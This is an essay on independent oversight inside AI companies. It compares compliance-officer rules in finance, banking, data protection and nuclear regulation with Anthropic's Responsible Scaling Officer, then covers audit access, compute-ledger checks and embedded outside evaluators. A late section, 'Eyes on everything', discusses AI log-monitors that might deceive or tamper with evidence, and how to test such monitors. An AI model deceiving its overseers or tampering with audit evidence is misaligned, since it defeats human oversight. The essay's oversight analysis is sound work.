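The chief compliance officer must report to the board in writing and meet separately with the independent directors, both at least once a year. Because the separate meeting is routine, the officer can raise a problem privately without having to request a meeting, which would alert others that something is wrong.

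The written report has to cover any violation of securities law or the fund's own policies, and any weakness in how those policies are designed or carried out, that the board would reasonably need to know about. Because weaknesses count as well as violations, an AI company's witness with the same duty would have to report something like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers as soon as anyone found it, without first deciding whether it broke a promise.

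Rule 38a-1 also bars officers, directors and employees of the fund, its adviser or its main distributor from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the CCO. The ban on misleading would probably be the most useful part for a witness at an AI company. If the fifteen people in a closed compartment gave the witness a doctored summary, they would breach the ban even if the underlying work was permissible.

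The SEC let the adviser keep employing the CCO. It thought an officer employed only by the fund would be cut off from daily operations and would depend on information filtered through the adviser's senior managers, whereas an insider could get it directly from the trading desk. Managers would also be unlikely to consult an outsider before making a decision. The SEC accepted that an employee of the adviser might have divided loyalties, and relied on the board's control of the post to counter them.

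Fund management companies asked to keep a system in which several compliance managers at different firms each watched one part of a fund's business. The SEC refused because that system split responsibility and kept boards away from compliance staff. An AI company that appointed a separate checker for each compartment would recreate the arrangement that the SEC blamed for serious lapses.

The rule is weakest on access, because it gives the CCO no general right to inspect files. The SEC expects a fund's contracts to give the CCO regular reports, special reports when problems arise, and direct access to compliance staff at the firms that serve the fund.

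### Banks: any file, without waiting for a complaint

Banking guidance is much stronger on this point. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, set out its principles in *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005), which it still lists as current. They are guidelines, so how far they bind a bank depends on its national supervisor.

Under the principles, compliance staff should be able, on their own initiative, to speak to any employee and obtain any records or files they need. Other staff have a duty to cooperate. The compliance team can investigate possible breaches in any department where compliance risk exists and bring in outside specialists.

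Anthropic's RSO probably hears about the fifteen people who use an untested model to sort training data only if somebody complains. The Basel principles let a compliance function act "on its own initiative", so a head of compliance with that right could look at the work without waiting for a complaint. But the right covers records "necessary" for the job, and the principles do not settle who decides what is necessary. A team leader could argue that a codeword project has nothing to do with compliance, so a company that copied this clause for a witness should let the witness decide.

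The Basel Committee also tries to separate the head of compliance from the business they check. A head of compliance who belongs to senior management should not directly run a business line, and compliance staff should preferably do no other work, although the committee makes allowances for small banks. Their pay should not depend on the results of the business line they monitor, but linking it to the performance of the whole bank is generally acceptable.

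That last allowance makes sense if the temptation to cheat comes from one trading desk. It makes less sense at an AI company, where breaking a promise about research could raise the value of the whole company, so a witness paid largely in shares would gain from staying quiet.

When a head of compliance leaves, the board and the bank's supervisor should both learn the reasons. A bank can still force the officer out, but management has to explain why to two bodies that can also ask the officer for their own account.

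In other respects, the bank officer is closer to management than the fund officer is. Senior management sets up the compliance function, which assists and normally reports to it. The head of compliance may go straight to the board when that seems necessary, but the principles do not give the board a veto over the appointment. They do add a second check, which is that internal audit, which tests management's controls, should be separate from the compliance function and review it periodically.

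### Swap dealers: a signed report to the regulator

Neither the fund officer nor the bank officer has a general duty under these texts to tell a regulator what they find. Rule 3.3 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, goes further. It covers futures brokers and the main dealers in swaps, contracts to exchange payments linked to something such as an interest rate.

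Each year, the CCO of such a firm writes a report on how well its compliance policies work, what should improve, what resources the firm devotes to compliance, and any material noncompliance and the response to it. After the board or the chief executive reviews the report, it must reach the CFTC within 90 days of the end of the firm's financial year. Under the version of the rule in the CFTC's *Chief Compliance Officer Duties and Annual Report Requirements for Futures Commission Merchants* (2018), the CCO or the chief executive must certify, under penalty of law, that to the best of their knowledge and reasonable belief the report is accurate and complete in all material respects. If the firm later finds a material error, it must promptly send a corrected version.

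The CFTC's guidance is meant to prevent empty reports. A report that recommends no improvements may raise doubts about whether the firm carried out a proper review. If the firm has cut its compliance staff or budget, the report should explain why the remaining resources are enough. If last year's report promised a change, this year's should describe the result. An AI company could require the same of a witness, and most of the answers would not mention training methods.

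The CFTC declined to define "material noncompliance", reasoning that firms differ too much for one standard. Instead, a firm's report should explain the standard it used. Under this approach, Anthropic could still decide that running a sabotage test three weeks late created no material risk, but it would have to show a regulator the standard it used to decide that.

The 2018 amendments also softened some duties, for example by requiring the CCO to take only "reasonable steps" to resolve conflicts of interest. Better Markets, an advocacy group, objected that the proposals made compliance officers less accountable. The CFTC wanted clearer duties and closer agreement with the SEC's parallel rule for security-based swaps.

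The rule also constrains chief executives less than Rule 38a-1 does. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 3.3* (2013), either the board or the senior officer (the chief executive or an equivalent) appoints the CCO and approves their pay, and only the board or the senior officer can remove them. The CCO can ask to meet with the board or the senior officer at any time. This protects a CCO from an angry head of trading, but a chief executive who ordered a breach may be able to dismiss the CCO and sign the certificate.

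### Data protection officers: no instructions and no clashing job

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. Under Article 38, an organisation must involve this officer in good time in every issue about the protection of personal data. It must also give the officer resources and access to the data and the operations that use it. Nobody may instruct the officer on how to do their tasks, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

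The officer checks compliance with the organisation's own data protection policies as well as with the law, so the role already extends to promises a company has made voluntarily. The officer must also keep secrets, so one job can combine wide access with strict confidentiality. A company would need the same combination from a designated witness who enters its compartments.

The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. This protection depends on the employer's motive, and an employer can usually cite another reason, such as a reorganisation. Rule 38a-1 avoids this problem because the board must approve any removal, whatever the reason. German law instead allows dismissal from the post only for just cause, and generally protects the officer's employment for a year after they leave the post.

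*X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a German case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), tested how far such protection can go. An employee who chaired X-FAB's works council, the body that represents staff, also served from 2015 as data protection officer for X-FAB and several related companies. In 2017, the data protection regulator in the state of Thuringia asked for the officer's removal, and the companies complied. The officer sued to keep the post and won in the two lower courts.

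The CJEU held that a country may require just cause for dismissing the officer, but the rule must not keep an officer in the post who can no longer act independently. It also held that another job creates a conflict of interest if it involves deciding the objectives and methods of data processing, because the officer has to review them. National courts must judge each case on its circumstances, including how the organisation is structured.

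Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) then ruled against the officer in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023), holding that the duties of a works council chair and a data protection officer are incompatible and that the conflict justified the removal. In *Two hats, many clashes*, the law firm Matheson gives a more common example of such a conflict, a data protection officer who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer.

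The two people known to have served as Anthropic's RSO were its chief technology officer and its chief science officer. The ruling concerns personal data and does not legally bind the RSO. An equivalent test for AI development would be whether the checker helps decide what the company builds and how, as a chief science officer almost certainly does.

An RSO with no other job would be a harder case. Anthropic could argue that someone who approves or blocks a plan did not choose it, and a veto is different from control. But the RSO also decides what the policy means, and so affects which methods the developers can use. The German outcome suggests that a court might not accept Anthropic's argument, since a works council chair surely has less influence over a company's data processing than the RSO has over Anthropic's models.

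### Nuclear plants: freedom from cost and schedule

Of the five models, the nuclear rule is the least specific about hiring and firing, but it addresses the pressure on checkers most directly. Appendix B to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations governs quality assurance, which means checking, auditing and inspecting whether people have done safety-related tasks correctly. Slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2009) quote the rule as requiring that the people who do this work have enough "authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, start or recommend solutions, and verify that the solutions are in place. They must also report to a level of management that gives them sufficient independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

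The schedule is also an obvious source of pressure at an AI company. If the sabotage test takes three weeks and a rival is about to release a model, the checker is under pressure even if nobody threatens them, because everyone in the meeting knows what the company could lose by waiting.

The clause protects everyone who performs quality assurance, while Rule 38a-1 and Rule 3.3 focus on one named officer. A witness at an AI company would probably need assistants to read code and test records, and a manager could pressure an assistant without speaking to the witness.

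The power to verify that a problem was fixed would also help. A quality assurance inspector can go back and check, while the engineer who reported the missing sabotage test has to wait for Anthropic's next Risk Report to learn what the company did about it.

Nuclear operators must control changes to their quality assurance programmes, as the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* explains. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the Responsible Scaling Officer's express power to order a full assessment of a model. The company needed approval from its own board to make the change, but did not need approval from a regulator.

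### The posts side by side

The last row of the table describes the RSO as Anthropic's published policy does.

| Post | Access | Appointment | Removal | Reporting line | Conflicts | Duty to tell a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund CCO, Rule 38a-1 | No general right, but nobody may mislead the CCO | Board, including most independent directors | Board, including most independent directors | Board; yearly private meeting with independent directors | May work for the adviser | None in the rule; the fund keeps the CCO's reports |
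| Bank head of compliance, Basel principles | Any necessary record and any employee, on own initiative | No board veto | Board and supervisor learn the reasons | Senior management, with direct access to the board | No direct business-line duties; pay not tied to the line they check | No general duty; may liaise with regulators |
| Swap dealer CCO, Rule 3.3 | No general right | Board or chief executive | Only the board or chief executive | Board or chief executive | Must take reasonable steps to resolve the firm's material conflicts | Certified annual report |
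| EU data protection officer | Personal data and the operations that use it | The organisation | Not for doing the job | Highest level of management | No tasks that decide the aims and methods of processing | Must cooperate with the regulator and act as its contact |
| Nuclear quality assurance staff, Appendix B | Enough authority and freedom to find problems | Left to the operator | Left to the operator | A level that secures their independence | Sufficient independence from cost and schedule | None in this clause |
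| Anthropic's RSO | No written right to enter every compartment | Not specified | Not specified | Sends Risk Reports and decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approves models and interprets the policy | None in the policy |

The RSO is weakest on appointment and removal. Anthropic has committed to having an RSO, but not to keeping one whose decisions it dislikes. The table leaves out the RSO's greatest strength, the power to withhold approval from a model. Most of the other officers have to persuade someone else to act, although the SEC expects a fund's CCO to be senior enough to make colleagues follow the rules.

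None of the regulated posts is strong on every measure, but a company could combine their best clauses without a new law. Anthropic's independent directors could control a witness's appointment, pay and removal, as a fund's directors do for its compliance officer. The witness could have the bank officer's right to open files and a data protection officer's freedom from instructions. The company could tell the Long-Term Benefit Trust why a witness had left, much as a bank tells its supervisor.

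### What a company cannot copy

A company cannot by itself give its compliance officer the backing of a regulator. A fund that lacks adequate compliance policies breaks the SEC's rules even if no investor has lost money, and SEC examiners can inspect the chief compliance officer's reports, which the fund must keep for at least five years. If the fund's adviser dismissed the officer without the approval of the fund's board, the SEC could take action. If Anthropic's board gave a designated witness the same protection, a later board could withdraw it.

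A regulator can also act against an officer who is too close to the organisation, as Thuringia's regulator did at X-FAB. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could partly fill this role through its power over the board, but the trust is part of the company's structure.

Governments have begun to regulate AI companies' safety policies. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But Anthropic handles its SB 53 obligations in a separate document, so a regulator enforcing that law does not automatically protect the person in charge of the voluntary policy.

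The regulated officers also have more settled rules to apply. To catch late trading, a fund's CCO can compare the time of an order with the time the fund set its price, because any later order must get the next day's price. No comparable check can establish whether sorting training data counts as research. The regulated officers' rules also contain vague words, such as "material" and "sufficient", but regulators and courts can settle what they mean, as they did when the officer at X-FAB argued for one reading of "conflict of interests" and lost. At Anthropic, the RSO decides what the policy means.

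The SEC also relied on the job market to deter CCOs from hiding serious failures. It expected that a CCO who did so would lose the post and struggle to find another, because other funds' boards would be unlikely to approve the appointment. That threat works in an industry with many funds and boards. But only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so a witness who exposed a breach at one of them would be applying to its rivals for the next job, and they might prefer someone less strict.

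## How an officer could see every compartment

Under the Basel principles, a bank's head of compliance can ask for any file they need. That right doesn't help with a compartment the officer doesn't know exists. If an AI company let its witness open everything but nobody mentioned a group of fifteen people with a secret training method, the witness could work there for years without being refused access and still not know about the group.

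A witness therefore has to learn that each compartment exists before trying to understand what happens inside it. A company can help with both, mostly with records it already keeps.

### Finding a compartment nobody has mentioned

The officer can start with a master register that lists every compartment with its codeword, purpose, owner, opening date and members. Because the register contains only what people entered, the officer needs to check it against records that other staff keep for other reasons.

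The company's own security system is a good source of information about which compartments exist. RAND's stricter levels require confidentiality agreements and encryption keys for each compartment, and somebody has to issue them. If the officer can see every agreement and key, an agreement or key without a matching entry in the register suggests that the register is missing a compartment. Stricter security makes this check more effective, although tighter compartments rarely help oversight.

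Organisation charts and board minutes also help. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, considered which information auditors at an AI company should see, and found the clearest case for unrestricted access to these documents. Auditors need them to work out which units exist, and a leak would do little damage. The documents show only the official structure, though, so the officer also needs ledgers of computing power and pay. Chips and researchers are expensive, so the finance department tracks spending on them.

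Finally, the company could require notice to the officer before any compartment opens. Its software could enforce this by issuing no codeword or key until the notice has gone out. A compartment opened without notice would then break the rule whatever it contained, and the officer could report it at once, without first settling whether its work, such as sorting training data, counts as research.

### An example with 8% of the computing power missing

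A hypothetical company with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The officer compares the chip-hours used that month with the register.

| Use | Share | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | 45% | 16.2 million |
| Serving customers | 30% | 10.8 million |
| Research projects on the register | 17% | 6.12 million |
| No listed project | 8% | 2.88 million |

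The missing 8% equals 4,000 chips running all month. The officer asks for the original job records and finds that half of the gap has harmless causes, such as idle chips, repairs and crashed jobs. Another one percentage point comes from engineers who tested new hardware without assigning the work to a project.

That leaves 3%, or about 1,500 chips. The jobs on those chips all belong to one cost centre, which has no entry in the register. According to the payroll, fifteen people charge their time to that cost centre.

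The officer now knows that a compartment is missing, roughly how big it is and whom to ask, without learning anything about the training method. It may be missing only because someone forgot to fill in a form, but the officer can now investigate.

The comparison works only if the total comes from someone other than the teams that report their use, such as the staff who keep the hardware inventory. The officer should also read a sample of the listed jobs to check that the labels fit the work. An 8% gap is large, but a small research project could fall within the ledger's ordinary error, so the payroll, the confidentiality agreements and the notice rule matter more than the chips for projects of that size.

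### Understanding what is inside

Once the officer has found the compartment, its members will probably offer a briefing. A briefing is quick and polite, but the officer can decide what is relevant only by seeing the original records.

Gomez and colleagues sort the records an auditor might need into four kinds. The table applies these kinds to the engineer's report that a team had skipped a sabotage test.

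| Records | Examples | What the officer could learn about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who had the authority to let the model start work |
| Procedural | Written procedures, test methods | Whether the planned test was any good |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Whether staff normally follow the procedure, and what happened this time |
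| Technical | Logs, test results, code | Whether the test ran, when, and on which model |

Gomez and colleagues argue that without operational records, auditors can judge how a company designed a safeguard but not whether it works. They give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, and an inspector who read only those documents might have been satisfied, but the company had left known security flaws unpatched.

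Professional auditors distinguish "reasonable assurance" from "limited assurance", and may offer only the latter if they can't get enough evidence. A witness should do the same. "I read the logs and the test ran on Monday" is a much stronger statement than "the team told me the test ran on Monday", and a director needs to know which one the witness is making.

Reading originals takes time. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that last six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. At seven weeks each, an officer working alone could review about seven compartments a year. A company with thirty compartments would need about four years for a full round, and by then many of its methods would be obsolete. The officer therefore needs staff and has to start with the riskiest compartments. Adding a few at random would mean that no team could count on being left out.

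The officer will also need specialists, and the best ones may already work at the company. Gomez and colleagues warn that people from technical teams could end up auditing safeguards they recently helped design, and suggest a cooling-off period. If only a handful of people at the company understand a given method, a cooling-off period may leave the officer with only outsiders to ask.

### The surveillance programme that an inspector general did not know about

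Inspectors general audit and investigate US government agencies from within. Their experience with secret programmes is the closest precedent for a witness who can enter every compartment, and some of it is discouraging.

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international communications without a court order. By June 2002, more than 500 people had clearance for the programme, according to a leaked NSA report quoted by EFF, a digital rights group. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of it until that August. Telling the inspector general earlier would have added very little to the risk of a leak.

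The inspector general's office later tried to find out exactly why it had been left out, but could not. *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*, a post on the emptywheel blog, quotes the relevant passage. The NSA's general counsel recalled that the president would not allow a briefing any sooner. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, thought a briefing inappropriate while nobody knew how long the programme would last. Neither man's explanation included a fear that the inspector general would leak.

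Five inspectors general reviewed the programme in their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Alberto Gonzales, White House counsel when the programme began, told them that the president personally decided every request to admit someone without an operational role. So the person who had authorised the programme also controlled who could check it. An AI company would have the same problem if its chief executive could decide which compartments the officer hears about.

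Officials outside the programme had little chance of discovering it by asking around. CIA analysts wrote the threat assessments that supported each renewal, but at first they did not know about the programme or what the assessments were for. James Baker, who ran the Justice Department office that handled surveillance applications, gained access only after he noticed strange, unattributed language that hinted at a secret programme.

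Once the NSA's inspector general had access, the office carried out three investigations and ten reviews. In 2005 it compared the phone numbers and internet addresses approved for interception with those actually being intercepted. The lists did not match because staff had failed to remove some targets, failed to add others and mistyped a few. This check, much like comparing a compute ledger with a register, found errors without anyone inside the programme having to admit them.

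### What the second readers found

The programme's legal review shows how limiting access to a document can prevent it from being properly checked. For the first year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel with access, and he drafted the opinions concluding that the programme was lawful. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, did not know about the work. The office normally put its opinions through rigorous peer review, but none of Yoo's colleagues there was cleared to review his.

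The attorney general, John Ashcroft, approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme, so he had hardly any time to use his access to it. Hayden then took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the programme was lawful.

Yoo left in May 2003. Patrick Philbin took over as adviser on the programme and began raising concerns with Ashcroft in August. Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, joined him that autumn. According to the five inspectors general, Philbin and Goldsmith found that Yoo had argued that the main surveillance law did not restrict the president in wartime, but had not mentioned its section on wartime. That section allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. They also found that Yoo's legal opinions did not accurately describe some of what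 the NSA was doing.

The 15-day provision was in a published statute, so a competent second lawyer could find the first flaw once allowed to read the opinion. Philbin and Goldsmith could find the second flaw only by comparing the opinion with the secret activities themselves. A witness at an AI company would face both kinds of problem, and a summary might conceal either.

James Comey, the deputy attorney general, gained access to the programme in early 2004 and agreed with the two lawyers. In March the White House renewed it without the Justice Department's approval. Several senior officials at the department and the FBI nearly resigned before the White House agreed to changes.

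The newcomers, Goldsmith and Philbin, still worked out a new legal argument for part of the programme, and advised Ashcroft to keep approving the programme while they finished their analysis. The NSA's inspector general found no intentional misuse, but had mainly checked whether staff followed the president's authorisations, while the lawyers asked whether the authorisations were lawful. A witness needs to ask both questions, and to check the RSO's rulings as well as whether staff followed them.

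Members of Congress and their staff received 17 briefings before the press exposed the programme in December 2005. According to Hayden, nobody at any of them suggested that the NSA should stop. He had an interest in remembering it that way, and several congressional leaders disputed Gonzales's account of one meeting. Still, the lawyers who forced a change had the documents in front of them, and that very likely made a difference.

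### When "all records" does not mean all

A programme was kept secret from the NSA's inspector general. The Justice Department's inspector general, by contrast, knew which records they wanted, but the FBI would not hand over some of them.

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave inspectors general access to all records available to their agencies. But from 2010, FBI lawyers argued that more specific laws protected some material, including grand jury testimony, wiretap recordings and credit reports. In 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel largely agreed with them. Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which gives inspectors general access despite other laws, unless a law expressly limits the access of inspectors general.

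An AI company could easily have the same dispute. Its policy might grant the officer access to all records, while each compartment's confidentiality agreement forbids members to discuss the work with anyone not on the list. A nervous engineer would probably obey the agreement, which is specific and which they signed. The company can avoid this by naming the officer in every agreement as someone members may talk to. It could also require anyone who refuses a request to explain why in writing to the independent directors within a few days. Otherwise a team could delay the officer for months without openly refusing.

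### Internal audit at an AI company

Most large companies have an internal audit department that examines other departments. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that AI companies should set one up. He found no public evidence that any leading developer had done so.

Internal audit is independent of senior management and reports to the board. According to Schuett, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the company's risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust that account. Without internal audit, part-time directors depend on what executives choose to tell them.

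Schuett proposes that auditors check whether a company complies with its own safety framework. Such frameworks may require a company to pause development if its safeguards are inadequate. A pause is very expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether people are taking the commitments seriously or treating them as a formality.

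He also suggests that internal audit could receive whistleblowers' reports, since auditors are independent of management but inside the company. The engineer who noticed the missing sabotage test could not attach her logs to her report, but an auditor with access to every compartment could read them.

Schuett acknowledges weaknesses in the proposal. Audits annoy people and may delay releases by weeks or months. Senior managers may find informal ways to influence the auditors. Few people know both AI and auditing, so he recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. The shortage would be worse for witnesses, who must be skilled enough to understand a secret training pipeline and willing to spend their days checking other people's work.

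Schuett's article does not settle how much auditors should see. Gomez and colleagues come closer to proposing staff with clearance for everything. They start from the professional standard that internal auditors have unrestricted access to the data, systems and people their work requires. But they accept that AI companies may want exceptions. A company could restrict its most sensitive material to the internal audit team, or even to the team's head, while outside specialists work from checked answers and structured questionnaires.

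That last arrangement protects secrets well, but it relies heavily on the head of audit, who may not understand the evidence. The specialists who know what a good answer looks like aren't allowed to see it. Letting a specialist into a single compartment for a few weeks would often be better. Gomez and colleagues describe several ways to limit the danger of this, including secure reading rooms, time limits and monitoring of each session.

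### "Eyes on everything"

Even a well-staffed officer could not read every log that an AI company produces. Under Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan, AI systems would do much of the reading, searching central logs of all critical development work for problems, including worrying behaviour by other AI systems.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, still showed the plan as an open goal on 19 October 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027. The wording and the date had not changed since May. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, roadmap goals are public targets, not hard commitments, so missing the date would not in itself break a promise.

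Anthropic wants the records so it can prevent theft and sabotage, detect tampering with training, and keep its models in line with its published constitution, which describes how they should behave. The same records could also be used to check whether management keeps its safety promises, though that is not among the stated reasons. For example, if a team skipped a sabotage test, a search of the central logs could show that the model started work without one.

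The system's central logs could also be incomplete, because somebody has to decide which activities are "critical". An officer could check the logs against the compute ledger, as with the register of compartments. If the logs covered only 92% of the chip-hours in the ledger, the officer would want to know about the other 8%.

A more serious objection is that the AI reading the logs may itself be untrustworthy. Anthropic raises a version of this worry in its policy. Once AI systems can automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and they may also be able to deceive and to tamper with evidence. The policy therefore recommends very high standards of evidence, including a careful check for manipulation by AI systems. Gomez and colleagues note a related problem with automated auditing: the audit tools need auditing too, and so on without end.

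In practice, an officer can stop the regress by testing the AI. The officer could plant known problems in the records and count how many the AI finds, have a second, unrelated model read the same logs, and ask people to read a random sample of the entries that the AI marked as harmless. These tests would measure the AI's error rate on the kinds of problem tested, though they would not prove that the AI is honest.

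One of Anthropic's own checks shows why such tests matter. For a time, the company reviewed a representative sample of its later-stage training data for serious conflicts with the constitution that its model Claude could detect. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and retired goals, explains that the company stopped running the review routinely because it found nothing that existing checks had not already caught. A later rerun also flagged nothing.

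When a new check finds nothing that the old ones missed, the data may be clean, or the new check may miss the same errors. Planting a few errors would help to show which is true. Dropping such a check is a sensible way to save effort, but a witness should at least have a say first, since managers will always be able to find a better use for the staff.

More encouragingly, the same archive reports that Anthropic now digitally signs all text traffic between its internal systems and its models, and has built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights. The signatures have already caught one rare, harmless fault. These tools would help an officer establish that a log entry came from the model named in it, but not whether the model's judgement was good.

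### One person who knows everything

RAND's strictest security level would, with good reason, rule out an officer with access to every compartment. The officer would add only one name to each compartment's list of fifteen, but could combine information from all the compartments.

But an officer can have the right to open every file without reading them all. To establish whether the fifteen used an untested model, an officer needs the test records and the date the model started work, and rarely needs the training method. The register and the ledgers reveal even less of the company's secrets. An officer could know of every compartment, look closely at seven a year, and learn only a small part of those secrets.

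The company can also apply the same controls to the officer as to its other privileged staff. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies should restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, so that no insider can misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Read-only access in a secure room, with no way to take files out, would be enough for most checks, because a witness doesn't need to change a model or copy its weights.

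Some risk remains because the officer can remember what they read. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how valuable the secrets are and how else the company can show that it keeps its promises. If a company has already cut most employees off from the evidence, I expect a strong case for one carefully restricted officer.

The lab should log the officer's reading too, in case the officer leaks information. But those logs would reveal whom the officer is investigating, so they should go to an independent director for review rather than to the managers whose compartments the officer has opened.

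## Outside evaluators with employee-like access

A compliance officer who can open every file is still paid by the company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began trying another kind of witness, the embedded evaluator, who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee but has a different employer.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access. This was the first of the essay's three steps for building AI more carefully, and the other two need governments. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had taken the first step voluntarily and unilaterally.

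### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to resident bank examiners, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Government examiners have worked on the premises of the largest American banks for decades. An examiner who is there all year learns how the bank normally operates and can notice changes much more easily than a visitor with a list of questions.

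Those examiners also have legal powers, and the bank can't dismiss them. In the United States, examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime. If managers run the bank unsafely, the examiners' agency can order them to stop, fine them or remove them from their jobs.

An embedded evaluator has none of these powers. If the fifteen people with the secret training method refused to show an evaluator their test records, the evaluator could complain to management and perhaps publish the refusal, whereas a bank examiner's agency could subpoena the records.

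An evaluator such as METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, has one advantage over a bank examiner: it can publish its opinion of a company while the matter is still open. METR can't give orders, so publication is nearly all the power it has. Bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and the bank itself may not publish them, so the public usually learns of a problem only when it ends in a formal order.

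### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees had company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

That is probably more than most employees have, but "employee-like" access means less in a company that divides its information. Even the senior engineer with a pass to every room can't open the fifteen's files. An evaluator with the same information as the risk teams will also tend to miss the same problems. Those teams took many months to notice the gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

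Anthropic can also withhold some material. METR began a large assessment there in August, before the October announcement. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests during that work, although METR got more than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

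METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic says it can't veto the findings. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in categories fixed in advance. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories, so it could remove a great deal by reading "commercially sensitive" broadly.

Money is less of a problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It could survive a quarrel with Anthropic, but it would lose its access. No law requires Anthropic to host evaluators, so the company can presumably end the arrangement.

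Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a programme led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. That could pay for far more evaluators than METR can supply. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with AI developers.

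Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

### What METR saw and where it disagreed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show what a reviewer with access to private evidence can add. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

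For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for faster AI progress. The survey questions were the most revealing. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

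Anthropic had already disclosed that five of the 16 first gave a higher answer, and that it then contacted them. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR told Anthropic that the claim about "none of the participants" was therefore inaccurate, and expected the company to correct it. METR also thought the survey's wording could push people towards reassuring answers, since one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

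METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. At least sixteen employees had read the same survey questions, but METR had the job of criticising them.

Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate AI research. The review also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. The size of that speed-up had become a central question by the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the version METR read, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed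 that figure. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have known how close the judgment was.

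### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR published that review on 5 November together with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny reports its main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

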